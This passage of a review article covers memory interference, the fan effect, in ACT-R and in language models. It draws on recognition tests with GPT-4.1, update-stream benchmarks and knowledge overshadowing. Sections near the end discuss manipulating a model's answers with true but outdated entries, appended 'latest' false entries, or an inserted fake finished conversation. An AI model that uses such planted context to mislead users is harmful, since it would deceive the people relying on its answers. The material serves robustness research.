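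The simple formula for association ignores the rivals' strength because it assumes that a person is equally likely to need each of a cue's facts. It therefore can't explain why people in Anderson's unpublished data were slower on a fact with four study trials when its one rival had eight trials instead of two. The underlying ratio of probabilities does better. If study trials indicate what the person will need, the target's probability given the cue is 4/12 with the stronger rival and 4/6 with the weaker one, so the association is weaker by 0.69 with the stronger rival.

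### What a new rival does to the answer

A false statement in a language model's context may add a rival to a stored fact or strengthen an existing rival. The illustration below, which isn't fitted to any data, shows how that could affect the answer. It assumes that one of the facts under a cue is always retrieved, and that each fact's chance of being retrieved is its value of e^(*A*/*s*) divided by the total for all the facts under that cue, with *s* = 0.25 as before.

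Three equally active facts each have a share of 1/3. Raising the activation of one rival by 0.5 multiplies its term by e², or 7.4, and cuts the target's share to 1/9.4, or 0.11. The table shows the effect of adding a new rival that is 0.5 more active than an ordinary fact.

| Target | Other rivals | Target's share before | Target's share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 1.00 | 0.12 |
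| Ordinary | Two ordinary facts | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| 1.0 more active | None | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 1.0 more active | Two ordinary facts | 0.96 | 0.85 |

The two existing rivals greatly lower the ordinary target's initial share but barely affect its share after the new rival is added. The new rival changes more answers when the target starts alone, because more answers were correct to begin with. A strong target keeps most of its share with or without the existing rivals. High fan therefore makes an entity harder to recall correctly, but not necessarily much easier to manipulate. Ease of manipulation depends far more on the strengths of the target and the new rival.

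In *On the limits of spreading activation in ACT-R*, Fisher, Fegley and colleagues use a similar formula, but with *s*√2 in place of *s* and an extra term for the chance that retrieval fails. The pattern is the same with their noise value of *s* = 0.2 and no failures, where the 0.11 becomes 0.13, the 0.12 becomes 0.15 and the 0.10 becomes 0.11.

A more serious uncertainty is whether the new statement joins the same pool of facts as the old ones. The illustration assumes that it does, so a new fact about a person adds to the fan of the name, which lowers the activation of all the person's facts equally and leaves their shares unchanged. A larger fan might instead weaken only stored knowledge, while a statement in the context has a fixed activation of 1.5. With fans of one, the stored target from the worked example also has an activation of 1.5, so its share is one half. With fans of three,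 its activation is 0.40 and its share is about 0.01, so high fan would make manipulation much easier. Lewis and Anderson faced a similar problem because they could not tell whether people store fantasy facts together with true ones.

Context can also help a competing fact without adding a fact or strengthening one. Suppose a memory holds two facts about Nora Feld, that she lives in Leeds and that she grew up in Cork. The question "Where does Nora Feld live?" supplies two cues, her name and "live". Both cues support the Leeds fact, which has an activation of 1.15, but only her name supports the Cork fact, which has an activation of 0.40. Leeds has a share of 0.95. If a true sentence about her childhood puts the word "Cork" before the question, there are three cues, each with a weight of one third, and each fact gets support from two of them. Both activations are then 0.77, and the share of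 Leeds falls to one half. If a language model retrieved facts in this way, a text with no false statements could be enough to change its answer.

### Fits to human data

The ACT-R tutorial applies the equations to the response times from 1974. Its model starts with all the studied sentences in memory. When it gets a test sentence, it retrieves a studied sentence that shares the person or the place, then answers yes if both match and no otherwise. Reading the words and responding take a fixed 0.83 seconds, and the rest is retrieval time.

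The tutorial counts each cue as associated with itself, so one studied fact gives a fan of two. With *S* = 1.6 and *F* = 0.63 seconds, the model takes 1.084 seconds to accept a target when the person and place each have one fact, and 1.339 seconds when each has three. Anderson's participants took 1.111 and 1.357 seconds. Across all conditions, the correlation between predicted and observed times is 0.864, and the mean deviation is 49 milliseconds.

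The model also explains why people reject foils more slowly than they accept targets. To reject a foil, it retrieves a studied sentence that matches only the person or the place. That sentence gets activation from one cue instead of two, so it takes longer to retrieve. If the model rejected foils because retrieval had failed, the time would depend only on the threshold and fan would have no effect, contrary to the data. But the model can't reproduce every irregularity. For foils whose place had two facts, it predicts that a third fact about the person slows rejection from 1.320 to 1.358 seconds, whereas participants got faster.

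A stricter test comes from Pirolli and Anderson (1985), who had people practise recognizing the same sentences for ten days. The person and the place in each sentence were each associated with one or three facts. Anderson took *S* = 1.5 from earlier work, gave the person, the place and the word "in" equal weights, and let the base level grow as half the logarithm of the number of presentations. These choices fixed every activation in advance, so he estimated only *F* (890 milliseconds) and the time for reading and responding (597 milliseconds). The correlation between predicted and observed times was 0.986. Neither estimate affects it, because they only shift and stretch the predicted curve.

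In this model, retrieval takes about 2.1 times as long when both cues have three facts as when both have one. Practice divides both times by the same factor, so the difference in seconds shrinks while the ratio stays the same. A little over four times as much practice makes retrieving a high-fan fact as fast as retrieving a low-fan fact was at first. Pirolli and Anderson's participants eventually recognized high-fan sentences faster than they had originally recognized low-fan ones, but a substantial fan effect remained after ten days.

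These fits take the associations as given and don't explain how people learn them. Hiatt and her colleagues built a version that learns associations from experience, and it predicts both response times and error rates in fan experiments.

### Where the equations run into trouble

The laboratory data mostly cover fans of one to four. At larger fans, the formula can make a cue's association with its own fact negative, so thinking of a person would make a fact about that person less available. Fisher and colleagues show that the tutorial's model reaches this point when each cue has four facts. Activation drops below the threshold, the model starts guessing, and accuracy falls from 100% to 50% in one step. Adding noise makes the fall gradual, but accuracy on targets can then drop below 50%, and sometimes to zero, before guessing takes over. People know far more than four facts about themselves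 and their friends, yet seem to have little trouble answering questions about them.

In the same equations, increasing strength by raising the base level from 0 to 1.5 moves the breaking point from four facts to 22. The ACT-R software also replaces negative totals of cue support with zero by default, but Fisher and colleagues left this correction out because log-odds can be negative. They point out that testing people at high fans is hardly practical, since the number of pairs participants must study grows with the square of the fan. At two seconds a pair, one to three passes through the list would take about 0.7 to 2.1 hours for a fan of 25, and 11 to 33 hours for a fan of 100. Language models don't have this limit on study time, so they are easier to test in the range where the human theory is weakest.

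It is also unclear which facts to count. *The fan effect in overlapping data sets and logical inference*, by Kwok, West and Kelly, reports three experiments that raised the question of how wide a set of memories determines the fan effect. Modellers have a similar freedom in choosing the weights. In the worked example, if the weight is 0.8 for the person and 0.2 for the place, three facts about the person give a retrieval time of 0.54 seconds, while three facts about the place give only 0.28 seconds. In *Process, not representation* (1999), a reply to Radvansky, Anderson and Reder object that his rules for grouping facts into situations redescribe the results after the fact, but weights chosen to fit the data do the same.

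The timing equation uses only the activation of the retrieved fact. University of Groningen's *Retrieval by ACcumulating Evidence (RACE)* (2006) describes an extension in which facts compete and their activations change over time. According to the paper, this explains interference in general knowledge better than existing ACT-R models do. *F* may also change from one retrieval to the next. *Capturing Dynamic Performance in a Cognitive Model* (2022) treats it as a measure of how cautious a person is before responding, rather than as a constant of memory.

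A good fit does not show that people divide activation among links. In the model from *A whole-task brain model of associative recognition* (2023), pairs that share words have more similar representations. This similarity weakens their encoding in memory, so retrieval takes longer to produce a clear result. The model accounts for more than 95% of the variance in response times. Fan and similarity are separate factors in an experiment's design, but they might work through the same mechanism.

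### Networks without retrieval times

There is a reasonable case for applying ACT-R to language models. Cao and colleagues note that the theory treats memory as adapted to predicting what information a person will need next, a goal formally similar to training a language model to predict the next token. Activation in ACT-R represents log-odds, which can also be calculated from a language model's token probabilities. Researchers can therefore test whether a model's evidence for a fact falls in proportion to the logarithm of the fan, without measuring response time. Guo and colleagues' formula likewise uses accuracy in place of time.

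However, the support for ACT-R and its particular numbers, including the correlation of 0.986, comes largely from how long people took to respond. A researcher who applies the equations to a language model has to choose a new threshold and noise level, and as the worked example shows, the threshold alone can determine whether a larger fan causes many errors or almost none. The base level is also hard to apply because it depends on the time since each use. A model's weights don't change as time passes, and the human data provide no way to convert seconds into training steps or distance within a prompt.

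A deadline could substitute for retrieval time. Schneider and Anderson (2012) interrupted people with a signal to respond immediately, and fitted an ACT-R model to how accuracy grew with the time allowed. In the worked example, a person with 0.4 seconds for retrieval would retrieve the fact in time at fans of one but not at fans of three. A language model's fixed computation per token might work like such a deadline, so that what slows people down would cause the model to make errors. This is only an analogy, because the model's layers do not keep searching until they find a fact.

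Even a logarithmic decline would be weak evidence that a language model works like ACT-R. Any mechanism that divides a fixed total equally among *n* items gives each a share of 1/*n*, and the logarithm of that share is −ln(*n*). Attention divides a fixed total, using the same kind of formula as the illustration with rivals, so it would produce this decline whenever the scores were equal. But training can widen the gaps between scores, whereas ACT-R's formula subtracts ln(fan) no matter how useful it would be to tell the facts apart.

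ACT-R predicts that evidence for studied facts weakens as fan grows. But when Cao and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 on invented pairs in its context, the evidence for studied pairs stayed strong as fan grew, while the evidence for foils made of familiar parts rose. They consider this more consistent with global-matching models, memory theories in which an item's familiarity depends on its summed similarity to everything studied. On that account, a large fan leads a language model to accept false combinations while it still recognizes the true ones. Cao and colleagues plan to fit both kinds of theory to the individual answers to see which predicts them better.

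## Experiments that fill a language model's context with competing facts

Prompts are useful for testing interference because researchers can control how many facts share a cue and how often each fact appears. In some experiments, the model judges whether a particular pair was on a list. In others, the prompt assigns the same item several values in turn, and the model has to give a particular one, usually the latest.

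### Recognition tests in small models

Roberts and colleagues turned Anderson's 1974 experiment into a prompt. The prompt listed sentences such as "The Nurse is in the Studio", with the same pattern of fans as the original, and ended with an unfinished sentence, such as "According to the list, in the Park, the Doctor is". The researchers recorded the probabilities of "present" and "absent" as the next word. Because a single model can have quirks, they made 50 slightly altered copies of each model and took the median.

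Roberts and colleagues ran this experiment only on Mistral and SOLAR, two small open models from 2023, because only these two had shown a clear effect in a preliminary test of six models. In that test, each model read a list of half the items in a category, such as birds, and judged whether a given bird was on the list. When the bird was missing, Mistral and SOLAR gave "absent" a lower probability if it was a typical bird than if it was an unusual one. Llama 3 showed a slight tendency to do this, and Llama 2, GPT-2 and RoBERTa showed none. No bird appeared on a list more than once, so the test varied how typical the items were and not how many facts shared a cue, though Roberts and colleagues regard the fan effect as a special case of typicality.

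In this version of Anderson's experiment, both models became less certain that a pair was absent as the fan of the occupation grew. The fan of the place had a weaker effect in the same direction in Mistral and the opposite effect in SOLAR. For pairs that were on the list, neither fan had a significant effect. Roberts and colleagues suggest that a model has little reason to be uncertain once it finds the right sentence, but a model that finds nothing may have overlooked it. They compare this to searching a deck of cards, where a person is more likely to overlook a common card than a strange one.

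Part of the effect may arise simply because some of the absent pairs contained occupations or places that were nowhere on the list. These had a fan of zero, which should make the pairs easy to rule out. The correlation therefore mixes the difference between one fact and three with the difference between no facts and some. Roberts and colleagues also excluded probabilities below a cutoff, which they set between 0.3 and 0.45 after looking at the data. They caution that the effects may be weak compared with the probabilities, and that it is unclear whether the effects cause models to fail at recall.

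### False alarms in GPT-4.1

Cao and colleagues gave GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, lists of 32 sentences about people in places. When each person and place appeared once, 99.1% of its yes-or-no answers were correct. When 16 people and 16 places each appeared twice, accuracy fell to 91.5%. Two small open models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, each run only once per condition, did worse overall but followed a similar pattern.

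A larger experiment extended the range of fans to 20. Each study list had seven groups of 20 invented objects and 20 invented locations, with fans of 1, 2, 3, 4, 7, 12 and 20. The model read the resulting 980 pairs in random order, with no extra exposure to high-fan facts. It then judged all 980 pairs and 980 foils. The researchers did this with five sets of names, for a total of 9,800 judgments.

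The model made all its judgments for one list in a single growing context, so it read the later questions after many earlier ones. The table compares the smallest and largest fans, and the start and end of the test.

| Condition | Targets accepted (hits) | Foils accepted (false alarms) |
|---|---|---|
| Fan of 1 | 97.0% | 16.9% |
| Fan of 20 | 98.8% | 52.5% |
| First 280 questions | 95.5% | 12.7% |
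| Last 280 questions | 99.0% | 64.9% |

With a larger fan, the model accepted slightly more of the true pairs. It would have rejected more of them if the larger fan had made it lose the facts. But the hit rate alone can't show that the model kept the facts, because a model that had lost every pairing and accepted anything with familiar parts would also accept nearly all the true pairs.

The log-odds of "old" against "new" show that GPT-4.1's errors were false recognition and that it had not lost the pairings. For true pairs, the average log-odds rose from 6.6 at a fan of 1 to 8.3 at a fan of 20, and for recombined pairs (foils) they rose from −4.7 to 0. A model that had lost the pairings would give both kinds of pair about the same score. GPT-4.1 still scored true pairs far higher at a fan of 20, but it accepted about half of the foils. A stricter standard for answering "old" would probably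 remove many of these errors, since the scores for foils at that fan were widely spread and those for true pairs were tightly grouped well above zero.

The scores rose for true pairs as well as foils, so part of the change is a greater tendency to answer yes to any pair. The measure d′, which corrects for this tendency, was about 2.8 at a fan of 1 and 2.2 at a fan of 20, though Cao and colleagues found that it did not fall at every step in between. Old and new pairs thus became somewhat harder to tell apart, but by less than the tripling of false alarms suggests.

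The figure for a fan of 20 also calls for some caution. Twenty objects and 20 locations can form only 400 pairs, and the model studied all of them at this level, so no unstudied pair within the group was left to serve as a foil. At a fan of 12, there would be only 160 unstudied pairs for 240 foils. Cao and colleagues must have made these foils in some other way, perhaps by mixing names from different groups, which could affect how hard they were to reject. But false alarms began to rise at a fan of 3, where 340 unstudied pairs were available, so the direction of the effect does not depend on this problem.

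Accuracy clearly dropped between fans of 1 and 2 in the short lists, but the two fans gave similar results in the long lists. With 980 pairs in the context, the model already accepted 17% of foils at a fan of 1, so one more fact under a cue may have added little confusion. Unlike the long lists, the short lists used ordinary words and one fixed set of sentences for each fan, so particular words could have contributed to the drop in accuracy.

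A longer context had the same effect as a larger fan. As the test went on, false alarms rose and hits did not fall. The two effects may partly be the same phenomenon, because every question repeats an object and a location. By the end, a typical name had appeared in the context about three times as often as in the study list alone. The extra length could also have made the pairs harder to tell apart, and the experiment can't separate these explanations.

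Cao and colleagues also varied the strength of one fact in a short list by repeating it up to four extra times. This did little harm to recognition of the other facts, but it is a weak test of whether strong rivals interfere more, because at most two of the others shared a person or place with the repeated fact. In a test of similarity, the model read lists of related words, such as thread, pin, eye and sewing, and then judged whether a related word missing from the list, such as "needle", had been on it. The model accepted 11.4% of these missing related words, compared with 5.3% of other new words. The two small open models rejected all the missing related words.

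Every sentence on the study lists was true within the experiment, yet the model was more likely to accept a false combination when more of those sentences mentioned its parts. This comes close to manipulating the model without false statements. However, the question itself supplied the false combination. "Is the lawyer in the park?" gives the model a wrong answer to agree with, which a user who asks where the lawyer is would not do.

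### Streams of updates

*Unable to Forget*, by Chupei Wang and Jiaqiu Vince Sun, used open questions, which require the model to produce the answer itself. The test had 46 keys, each the name of a category such as visual art, tools or landforms. Each key received a series of values from its category, so a stream might contain "visual art: Braque", then "tools: hook remover", then "visual art: Pollock". The updates to different keys came in random order. Afterwards the model had to give the most recent value of every key.

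As the number of values per key rose from 3 to 400, each doubling lowered a model's accuracy by roughly the same number of percentage points. At 400 values, the largest models still had fairly high accuracy, but all but one in the next-largest group had dropped to about zero. People get more than 99% right, according to giantfish-fly's *PI-LLM Bench*, the dataset's accompanying page.

With few updates, the models' wrong answers were mostly values from just before the current one. With more updates, they came from further back, and with the most updates, the models often returned one of the earliest values or a word that had never appeared for that key.

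Wang and Sun also tried putting all of each key's values in a single block. Accuracy stayed near perfect up to a number of values that varied by model, then dropped almost to zero. According to the dataset page, this limit is 50 to 100 values for most models with fewer than about 600 billion parameters. A text of that size has at most 25,000 tokens, so the models failed long before the text filled their context windows. The blocks may be harder because 45 other blocks follow the current value of the first key, whereas in a random stream the current values are all near the end.

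More updates also make the text longer. To separate length from interference, Wang and Sun kept the stream the same size, with 125 or 350 values for each of the 46 keys, and varied how many keys the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta, went from nearly 100% correct when it reported two keys to under 5% when it reported all 46. The model had more answers to keep apart, but the text length and the number of old values per key stayed the same, so neither of those alone can explain the drop.

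The size of the drop in Wang and Sun's experiment also reflects the number of keys the model has to report, which makes the main result harder to interpret as a fan effect. A model that fails with 124 old values per key when reporting 46 keys may succeed when reporting two. A cleaner control would ask about one key and replace old values with unrelated text of the same length. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *When Context Changes*. The small open model Qwen2.5-7B was nearly perfect without old values but made more mistakes as their number grew, so competing values do cause errors.

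Wang and Sun also lengthened the values by joining several words, as in "BraqueBasquiatPopart". With 20 updates per key, going from one word to ten reduced every model's accuracy to below 40%. They argue that more updates, more keys and longer values all use up one limited capacity to resist interference. But longer values could lower accuracy even without more interference, because the model had to reproduce the whole string exactly. A model with a 90% chance of getting each word right would get all ten right only about 35% of the time.

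### Telling the model to forget

People can deliberately set aside outdated information when told to. To test whether models can too, Wang and Sun inserted an instruction late in the stream to forget all previous updates to a key. At 100 updates, this changed accuracy by less than 10 percentage points, and it made GPT-4.1 mini worse. Errors also clustered on the values just before the instruction, as if it had drawn attention to them. Telling the model to focus on what followed, or that a new session was starting, did not help much either.

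Another prompt made the model identify where in the text the answers would be before giving them. Models correctly placed the current values at the end, but accuracy did not improve. So the failures don't come from misunderstanding the task.

Wang and Sun did improve accuracy with one insertion, which interrupted the stream of updates with a fake exchange. In it, a user asked for the current values and the assistant gave made-up answers. A new message from the user then introduced the remaining updates as a fresh task. With this break, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well at 150 updates per key as it normally did at 30 to 45. Accuracy still declined as updates accumulated, but from a higher level.

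The fake exchange is relevant to manipulation because it changed which part of the context the model relied on without identifying any value as wrong. Here it improved the answers because everything before the exchange was out of date. If the correct information had come before the exchange, the model might have relied on it less. Someone who can insert text that looks like a finished conversation may therefore have more influence than someone who can only add an instruction to ignore earlier text. Wang and Sun did not test a harmful version.

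### First and last values

Chattaraj and Raj gave 39 models similar streams and asked for the first value of each key as well as the last. On average, models gave about 94% of last values correctly when each key had three values, and 3% when it had 300. Accuracy on first values was still 96% with 50 values per key, then fell to 73% with 100, 46% with 200 and 25% with 300.

Both questions followed the same text, so the correct answer had equally many rivals, and their number cannot explain the gap between 3% and 25%. Chattaraj and Raj attribute the gap to attention, which they argue favors early tokens because every later token can draw on them. They did not measure attention in the models and describe this as an after-the-fact explanation.

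The layout of the streams may also have made first values easier to find. Each stream opened with one value for each of the 46 keys, so a model could list the first values by copying that opening block. The last values were scattered among outdated ones. A reader working backwards from the end would need to go through about 200 entries, on average, to find the last value of every key, and about 150 of those entries would be outdated.

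Chattaraj and Raj classified more than 15,000 errors, including some from 15 further models that had not completed every condition.

| Type of error | Share of first-value errors | Share of last-value errors |
|---|---|---|
| No value given | 50.8% | 42.5% |
| Another value of the same key | 46.0% | 56.1% |
| A value of a different key | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| A value that was not in the stream | 0.9% | 0.2% |
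| A partly correct value | 1.8% | 0.7% |

Models' wrong values nearly always belonged to the right key. This is strong evidence that values sharing a cue compete, since the stream contained 45 times as many values for other keys as for the right one. The missing answers are harder to interpret. Chattaraj and Raj compare them to memories overwritten by later material, but the first values were still in the context. A model might also give no value because it stopped before the end of the list or wrote the answer in a form that the scoring program missed.

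The two studies disagree on some details. Wang and Sun found many invented values at high loads, while Chattaraj and Raj found almost none. With few updates, the models Wang and Sun tested tended to return the value just before the current one, whereas the old values returned in error in Chattaraj and Raj's data came mostly from the start of the stream. Differences in models or scoring could explain this. For now, there is much better evidence that old values intrude than there is about which ones do.

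When each key had 200 or more values, a model's accuracy on last values in any one session was usually either above 85% or below 5%. If the model recalled each of the 46 keys independently and was right half the time, its accuracy would usually be between 35% and 65%, so something must affect the whole session. Chattaraj and Raj suggest that attention settles on either early or recent values. Alternatively, a model that lists an old value for the first key may keep taking values from the same part of the stream.

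Length could also account for some of the decline, because Chattaraj and Raj did not hold it constant. A stream with 300 values per key has 13,800 entries, too many to fit in the smallest of their models' context windows, which ranged from 8,000 to 2 million tokens.

To compare models across all loads, Chattaraj and Raj calculated the area under each model's curve of accuracy against the number of values, plotted on a logarithmic scale. A model that made no mistakes would score about 188. OpenAI's o1, which writes out reasoning before it answers, scored 186.4 on first values and 22.0 on last values. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 178.4 and 170.3. A language model can therefore find current values despite hundreds of old ones.

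Interference may not be the cause of o1's extreme result. o1 scored 22.0, as did the smaller reasoning model o4-mini. The formula gives this score to a model that gets everything right with three values per key and nothing right with ten or more. It would be strange for o1 to find all 46 first values when each key has 300 values, but none of the current values when each key has ten. An output length limit or a scoring problem could also produce this result. The contrast with Claude Opus 4.5 is therefore better evidence of what Claude can do than of a weakness in o1.

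### Model size and reasoning

Wang and Sun found that larger models resisted interference better. They sorted 30 open models into four size groups, and size significantly predicted a score much like Chattaraj and Raj's (*p* = 0.005), but maximum context length did not. Together the two factors explained 26% of the variation in the score. In Chattaraj and Raj's data, the number of parameters explained 49% of the variation in first-value scores but only 6% for last values, which was not significant. Wang and Sun tested only last values, so the two studies can be compared only on those, and they disagree about whether size predicts the score.

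Chattaraj and Raj point out that they included more mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, so the total parameter count overstates their effective size. The sizes they give for commercial models are estimates, and some look wrong. For example, they list GPT-4.1 and its "mini" and "nano" versions all at 1,760 billion parameters. Such errors could hide a real relationship with model size.

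However, even among models whose size is known, size does not reliably predict the scores. Meta's Llama 3.1 scored 57.1 on last values with 8 billion parameters, 87.1 with 70 billion and 57.2 with 405 billion. The developer seems to matter more. All seven Claude models, including the small ones, scored above 120, but only two of the other 32 models did. Training probably explains much of this difference, although the study cannot show which part of training is responsible. Compression may also matter, since *Compress and Forget* (2026) reports that quantization, which stores a model's weights with less precision, amplifies proactive interference.

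Written reasoning did little to help models find the latest values in either study. Wang and Sun compared four models with versions that reason before answering, and only one reasoning version did better. They could test these versions only up to about 100 updates, because the reasoning became too long. The six reasoning models in Chattaraj and Raj's study averaged 178 on first values, compared with 150 for the others, but did poorly on last values. Tracking 46 keys at once may be an especially bad case for written reasoning, because a model that works through the stream step by step has to write a lot.

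### Results from newer models

The newest of those 39 models date from 2025, and later models have improved considerably on a related test, Multi-Round Coreference Resolution (MRCR). *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) describes it as a long conversation in which the user makes the same request several times and the model must then reproduce one of the responses. In an example from *Randomized YaRN Improves Length Generalization for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026), the model has to find the first of several formal letters about planning. The hardest version has eight matching responses, which differ mainly in their order.

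The company's announcement of a new model, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, reports scores for this version at two lengths.

| Model | 256,000 to 512,000 tokens | 512,000 to 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5% | 73.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100.0% | 96.3% |

The older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did much worse on the longer texts even though the number of rivals was the same. The effects of length and interference can therefore add up, and a test that varies only one of them may underestimate the problem. The programmer Simon Willison wrote that OpenAI may have overcome one of the persistent problems with long contexts. That is a fair reading of these scores, but the test used only seven rivals, and an update stream has hundreds.

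Some models can also handle hundreds of old values when the question is simple. In tests by Guo, Fang and colleagues, GPT-5 and Gemini answered all 36 questions correctly with 256 old values of the variable in question. Newer models still failed in most cases on harder material. After reading a log of 2,048 warehouse or software operations, GPT-5.6 Sol gave the correct current state in 9 of 40 cases and Claude Opus 4.8 in 18. These logs require the model to track items through many moves, so errors in working out the state may contribute as much as competition between old and new values.

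The dataset page for *Unable to Forget* lists GPT-5 and Grok 4 among the models that fail on its streams. GPT-5's success in the simpler test suggests that the number of keys matters here too. The claim that models cannot retrieve the latest of many values is out of date for questions about a single value, but it may still hold for requests for dozens of current values at once.

### From artificial lists to ordinary text

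In all these streams, every rival was a possible answer to the same question. The old values of "visual art" were all works, styles or artists, and each had once been the correct answer. By contrast, few facts about a person could be mistaken for, say, their home town. The recognition tests have the same limitation, because every fact under a cue linked a person or object to a place. The experiments therefore show that many similar rivals can interfere, but not that a long and varied biography would make a model worse at finding one detail.

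The lists also show which value is current only by the order of the entries, whereas a real document might give dates or explain that someone moved for a new job. Such details could help a model choose the right value, much as a coherent story reduced interference in people, but they could also add text that resembles the answer. *MINTEval* (2026) is closer to ordinary use, with questions about the latest and earlier states of changing facts, such as who produced an album, in long histories for AI agents.

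Chattaraj and Raj acknowledge that someone could use findings like theirs to design misleading inputs. Based on the streams, one way to do this without lying is to surround the current value with many genuine but outdated ones. This would often work against the weaker models. But it takes many entries under the same key, and an attacker who can add that much text could instead add one false entry at the end and present it as the latest value. The model would then give the wrong answer by following the task correctly, without any interference.

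## Evidence on facts stored in a model's weights

Researchers have much less control over training text than over a prompt, so they mostly have to compare entities that the model has already learned about. Entities with more associated facts have usually also appeared more often in the training text.

### Links and exposure

Sahu and colleagues found that five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, recognized a larger share of the facts about entities with more links. The trend was much weaker on T-Rex, one of their five knowledge graphs, whose entities all come from Wikipedia. They suggest that training text covers Wikipedia entities well even when those entities have few links. This supports exposure in training text as the cause of the main trend, because links mattered less where exposure probably varied less. However, they did not measure exposure.

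A score based on true statements can also hide a fan effect. In Cao and colleagues' tests of GPT-4.1, a larger fan did harm only by increasing false alarms. Sahu and colleagues' result could therefore mean that there was no fan effect, that greater exposure outweighed it, or that it appeared only in false alarms.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, built a graph of 432,562 facts and counted how many facts have each entity as their answer. They compared this count with the entity's exposure, measured by how often its name appears in 200,000 Wikipedia articles. Across 35,868 entities, the correlation was 0.41 on logarithmic scales, so either measure accounts for only about 17% of the variation in the other. ESPN and Dell Technologies, for example, are each the answer to at least 15 facts but appear only once in those articles.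 Researchers could therefore find entities that appear about equally often but are the answer to very different numbers of facts.

Matching entities by frequency would create a new problem, though. Suppose two people each appear 1,000 times in the training text, one with 10 facts and the other with 50, and every mention states one fact. Each fact about the first person then appears 100 times on average, and each fact about the second only 20 times. The second person's facts would be harder to recall even without any competition between them, and counting how often each name appears cannot rule this out.

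### Knowledge overshadowing

There is better evidence that a frequent fact can displace a rare one. In knowledge overshadowing, a model disregards the part of a question that picks out a rare case and gives the answer for a more common one. In one example from *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, a model was supposed to name a famous singer in North Korea but gave Kim Jong Un, the country's leader, because "North Korea" outweighed "singer". Similarly, when asked about a very famous African machine learning researcher, a Qwen model named Yoshua Bengio, who is Canadian.

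The formal definition uses two groups of training statements that share some of their words. The common group has *m* statements, which all lead to answer A, and the rare group has *n* statements, which lead to answer B. Each statement also has some words of its own. Overshadowing occurs when the model reads a prompt from the rare group and answers A. The measure of it is

*R* = (rate of answer A on rare prompts) / (rate of answer A on common prompts)

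The division corrects for how well the model has learned A. If the model gives A on 45% of rare prompts and 90% of common ones, *R* is 0.5.

The proposed law for the effect of relative popularity, *P* = *m*/*n*, is

*R* = α ln(*P* / *P*₀)

where α and *P*₀ are constants that researchers estimate from data. Each doubling of *P* adds the same amount, 0.69α, to the error rate. The law has the same form, with different constants, for relative length and for the number of parameters in the model. Relative length is the length of the whole prompt divided by the length of its distinguishing part. In "A famous singer in North Korea is", only "singer" is distinctive, so the relative length is seven. The law can hold only over a limited range, since an error rate cannot keep rising forever.

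The researchers trained models with 160 million to 13 billion parameters on sequences of random tokens, so that earlier knowledge could not affect the results. The training data contained no false statements. They varied popularity from 2:1 to 100:1 and relative length from 1 to 100, changing one factor at a time. *R* rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of each factor.

They then tested the law on models that had already learned ordinary language, by training them further on invented facts. In one task, five statements each placed a different event in Dubai, and a sixth placed another event in Istanbul. The models tended to answer "Dubai" regardless of the event. Lines fitted to the random-token results predicted the error rates in these tasks with an average relative error of 8%, so a prediction for a true rate of 50% would typically be off by about 4 percentage points.

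In these language tasks, the rare group had one statement at every ratio, so exposure to the target stayed constant as its rival became more frequent. Comparisons of famous and obscure entities lack this control. But each question had only two competing answers, so the experiment varied the rival's strength, not the fan. The extra statements were also about different events, which gave the model some reason to learn that the answer is Dubai for any event. Some of the errors may therefore be a reasonable generalization taken too far.

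The effect of model size is less certain. Larger models showed more overshadowing, whereas Wang and Sun found that larger open models resisted interference in the context better. The models tested here come from several families and have at most 13 billion parameters, so the results are a poor guide to much larger models.

A prompt's writer can control its length, and adding true text could shift a model's answer toward a strong stored association. When asked about a dead cat in Schrödinger's box, GPT-4o gave a 0% chance of finding the cat alive. When given a longer description of the box, which added nothing false and still said that the cat was dead, it answered 50%, the usual answer for the thought experiment. This is a single example from a 2024 model.

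### Recovering the rare answer

The remedy in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* is a method called CoDA, which changes how the model chooses its answer and needs no further training. It removes words from the question one at a time. If removing "African" barely changes the model's predictions, the word was probably having too little influence. CoDA then scores each possible next token by

ln *p*(token | full question) − ln *p*(token | question without the word)

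In an invented example, "Bengio" has a probability of 0.40 with the word "African" and 0.50 without it, while a suitable researcher has 0.10 with it and 0.02 without. Bengio scores −0.22 and the other researcher scores 1.61, so the other researcher ranks higher despite being the less likely name.

CoDA raised Mistral 7B's accuracy on the random-token questions from 21.6% to 49.5%, and Llama 2 7B's accuracy on questions about when invented events happened from 41.4% to 65.0%. It had little effect on general tests, although Llama 2's score on the MMLU exam questions fell from 42.7% to 41.2%. CoDA only reweights what the model already predicts, so many of the correct answers must have been present but overshadowed.

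A model can also get a fact wrong by giving a word that merely appears often in the same texts. Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, cite earlier work in which models named Toronto as the capital of Canada because "Toronto" appears with "Canada" more often than "Ottawa" does. They also trained models on sentences such as "The capital city of Andoria is Copperton", and the models then gave "Copperton" about the same probability after "is not" as after "is". The models had learned that the words go together but little about the relation between them.

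This could make interference broader than the number of plausible answers suggests. If a model had learned only that "Nora Feld" and "Cork" go together, Cork could compete with Leeds when the model is asked where she lives, even though the fact about Cork concerns her childhood. The wording of the training text matters. Zhang, Li and Wu also trained models on passages that linked a country to its capital only indirectly, by giving both the same color. Llama 3 8B then answered 98.8% of multiple-choice questions about the facts correctly, compared with 58.2% after training on the direct statements.

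### Names with two meanings

In an older test of strong and weak associations, *To Know or Not To Know?*, Sedova, Litschko and colleagues (2024) used 49 company names that also refer to something else, such as Apple, Jaguar and Boeing. They first confirmed that six models could describe both meanings, then asked for a property that fits only one of them, such as a founding year or a date of birth. They counted an answer as correct if it was about the right thing, even if the date was wrong.

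Sedova and colleagues had each model sort the names into groups to find out which meaning it preferred. Models chose the right meaning 85.4% of the time when they preferred it and 74.5% of the time when they preferred the other. Stating the type in the question, as in "company Apple", raised these figures to 99.0% and 85.1%. Even then, models sometimes used the meaning they preferred instead of the one stated. When asked about the date of birth of "a person Boeing", Mixtral replied that Boeing is a company.

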